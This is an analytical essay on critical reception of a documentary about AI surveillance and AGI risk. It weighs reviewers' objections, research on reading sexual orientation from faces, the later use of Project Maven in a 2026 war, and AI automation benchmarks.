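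Some reviewers did not find the film manipulative. In *Is There Any Hope Left for Us?*, Majsa called the music "grandiose but not manipulative" and said viewers learn enough to form their own opinions, but admitted feeling "a bit doomed" afterwards. A reviewer for the site Clapper thought Schei was trying to be unbiased and that many of the scientists seemed to want to help humankind.

Alarmism means making dangers seem larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. Ominous music can do that when it accompanies a doubtful forecast, but it doesn't exaggerate what happened in Xinjiang.

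### Two kinds of risk in one film

In a December 2020 review for Eye for Film, Andrew Robertson gave the film two and a half stars and made the fullest case against mixing present harms with speculative ones. Robertson saw two "dissonant strands", one about surveillance and the other about AGI. Robertson argued that the meaning of "AI" shifts during the film, so viewers can't always tell whether a speaker means existing software or a machine that nobody has built. The review also found little about money or governance. Finally, Robertson argued that the AGI passages weaken the case about surveillance, because viewers who find them far-fetched have a reason to doubt the rest.

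The complaint about money is a little harsh, since the film gives figures for Google's military contract and explains how advertising pays for Google and Facebook. The complaint about definitions is stronger. Speakers use "AI" for a program that ranks Facebook posts, a camera that estimates a shopper's age and a machine that might cover the Earth in data centres. Schei does define AGI early on, but with no presenter on screen, viewers have to keep track of which kind of AI each speaker means.

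At least one reviewer seems to have treated a present harm as a future one, which is the confusion that Robertson's argument predicts. Clapper lists predictive policing among the film's examples of how "the future could incorporate AI", and describes Xinjiang as a look at its potential future use. Yet Clapper correctly says in the same paragraph that American police already use such software and that the authorities in Xinjiang were already sending people to camps because of it.

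Other reviewers took the mixture of present and speculative harms as Schei probably intended. Ny Tid linked Sutskever's "infinitely stable dictatorship" to the checkpoints in Xinjiang and wrote that elements of the future dystopia were already real. One Room With A View made the same link. For these two critics, Xinjiang made an abstract forecast easier to imagine. Ferrell thought the film too broad but still credited Schei with "a knack" for connecting its parts.

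### The inevitability claim

Ny Tid objected to a claim the film's experts keep repeating, that nobody can stop this development. Its reviewer called the claim a "dangerous half-truth" and thought Schei should perhaps have challenged it more actively.

Ny Tid also explains why the claim is only half true. Armies want AI for strategic advantage, companies can make money from information about people, and the two increasingly work together. Ny Tid calls these forces irresistible but "not in themselves very mysterious". They consist of decisions by governments and companies, which could in principle decide otherwise. But if each laboratory believes that its rivals will go ahead regardless, each has a reason to go first, which is why Ny Tid describes the AI-dominated future as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

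The same review says that the dramatic warnings "sound more like advertising". A developer who warns that AI could keep a dictator in power for ever is also claiming that developers like him are building something enormously powerful. Investors and defence ministries may notice that claim more than the warning. The warning could be true even if he profits from it, but an interviewer has reason to ask what he stands to gain and why he carries on with the work.

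Some viewers came away with the claim that AI is inevitable. SKonMovies thought the film's main message was that AI "is inevitable and that humanity should be concerned". Taylor wrote that "there's no turning back". The film includes people who disagree, among them the interviewees who want a ban on turning AI into a weapon, but neither reviewer treated the question as open.

### Schei's answers, and the case for joining the two

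Schei gave her main defence to Business Doc Europe at the time of the premiere, before most of these reviews appeared. Asked how much comfort people could take from the film, she said they could take relatively little. She argued that most of the money in the industry goes into "spying, brainwashing and killing", a phrase one of her interviewees also uses, but she gave no figures. She added that AI was already strengthening biases in hiring, insurance and policing.

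Schei gave the harms more time because she thought they were larger, which partly answers the complaint about balance. It also confirms that she was arguing a case, as Cinema Bang suspected.

Asked about AGI, she said that more data and computing power were feeding the technology, and that science fiction was "becoming reality all over the place". She also described a race between countries, including the United States and China, in which ethics and human benefit "are not the main priority". Her remarks support a good case for covering both kinds of risk in one film. Companies that collect personal data to sell advertising can use that data, and the computers that process it, to develop more capable systems. The film presents Google as an advertising business, a military contractor and the planner of a censored search engine for China. Competition gives companies and governments a reason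 to rush both surveillance tools and AGI. A state that already had Xinjiang's cameras and databases could immediately use a more intelligent system to run them.

If that is right, rules about data, computing power or the concentration of ownership could reduce both dangers, and Robertson's strands are less dissonant than they look. But a shared cause doesn't make the evidence for them equally good. An investigator could study the Xinjiang program and talk to people who had lived under it, while in 2019 nobody could examine an AGI. Some remedies also differ, since a city can ban predictive policing without taking a position on superintelligence. The case for joining the subjects therefore doesn't excuse the shifting definitions or Clapper's mistake.

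Schei did not answer Ny Tid either. She told Business Doc Europe that it was time to "stop and ask these questions", which assumes that people can still choose. The film would have been stronger if she had put this view to the speakers who deny it.

### Reading sexual orientation from faces

The claim about Kosinski's research on faces is the easiest of the film's disputed claims to test. He and Yilun Wang collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating website, about half of them showing people seeking same-sex partners. They used an existing face recognition program to turn each face into a list of numbers, trained a statistical model to predict sexual orientation from those numbers, and tested it on photographs not used in training. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang insist that they did not build a "privacy-invading tool" and only showed what common software could already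 reveal.

Their accuracy measure is equivalent to showing the program one gay and one straight person and asking which is which, so guessing would score 50%, as Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell point out in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* With one photograph of each person, the program was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five, it reached 91% and 83%. Human judges scored 61% and 54% from single photographs.

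Critics mainly asked what the program had detected. Wang and Kosinski thought that gay men's faces tended to be slightly more feminine in shape and lesbians' faces more masculine, and they linked this to hormones before birth. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspected grooming, glasses and camera angles. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that they could pick out the lesbian in a pair of women 63% of the time just by knowing whether each wore eyeshadow. Adding six more questions, about things like hair length and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost as accurate as the program was with a photograph.

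Two later studies used different photographs. For *A Replication Study*, Leuner (2019) collected 20,910 from dating websites, without limiting them to one race or country, and reached 68% for men and 77% for women. A separate model trained on heavily blurred faces scored 63% and 72%, which suggests that colour and brightness carry much of the information. But Leuner found no link between head angle and orientation. He also ran his models on portraits in which the critics had changed their own make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle, and the predictions stayed the same. For *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) covered the faces until only a thin border of background remained, and even those pixels predicted orientation better than chance. The photographs therefore do contain information about orientation, but a good part of it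 is not the shape of the face.

The original data are also disputed. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, Gelman published an anonymous psychologist's report that reanalyzing the posted files gave scores below 57%. Gelman had not checked the code, and an error that mismatched the faces and their labels would produce the same drop. If the report is right, it would weaken the original paper but not Leuner's result.

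Even an accurate program makes many mistakes when it looks for a small group. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, assume that 4% of adults are gay and that a program correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. Among 1,000 adults, it would flag as gay 36 of the 40 who are gay and 96 of the 960 who are straight. Only 36 of the 132 people flagged, or 27%, would be gay.

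Kosinski and Wang reply that a user can set a stricter threshold. In their example, 70 of 1,000 men are gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 53 are straight, but nine of the top ten are gay. Selecting only those ten misses the other 61 gay men. A government that persecutes gay people might accept either kind of error, so Kosinski's warning about privacy holds despite most of the criticism of his science.

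The film's narrow claim, that software did better than human judges with such photographs, is well supported, but some viewers heard a much broader one. Knox disliked the film's pessimism but still stated as fact that computers can already detect sexual preferences, politics and likely criminality from faces. For politics, *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* reports 61% accuracy, against 50% for a coin toss, and only 57% for male members of the Danish parliament. For criminality, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a Chinese paper that reported almost 90% accuracy from identity photographs, and they treat it as a revival of physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of reading character from faces. Wilkinson's "if true" was a sensible reservation that Schei could have included in the film.

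### Project Maven after the film

Maven has become far more important since Schei covered it. Google did not renew its contract after employees protested, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. Palantir, which the film discusses mainly as a supplier to police and immigration authorities, later provided the Maven system. During the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026, the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

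One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is still in dispute. Newsweek described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

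These events support the film's decision to treat military AI as a serious present danger, but they don't confirm the interviewee's view that weapons that choose their own targets were "very close". The system reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). But 1,000 targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Many officers can work at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but it raises the question of how carefully a person can check a machine's suggestions at that speed.

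Maven also gives some support to both sides of the argument about inevitability. Google's employees helped get the company out of the programme, which shows that people inside the industry can refuse to take part, but the programme grew after Google left.

### Machines doing people's jobs

SKonMovies took the film's account of AGI to mean that mass unemployment is possible, although Sutskever expects AI to solve unemployment. No system came close to AGI in 2019, so a critic could reasonably call the whole subject speculative.

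*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) provides a partial measure of progress toward AGI. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. This more than sixteenfold rise in 13 months makes Schei's interest in AGI look more reasonable than it did to some reviewers in 2020.

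It is still less than half of the projects, and the index includes only work that a freelancer can do remotely, which excludes nursing, plumbing and all other physical work. A client who can get a good result from a machine may dismiss a worker or may order more work. AI that does every job better than people, and unemployment on the scale that SKonMovies had in mind, are therefore still forecasts. So is Sutskever's fear that such machines would treat people as people treat animals. That depends on what goals such machines would have, which the index doesn't measure.
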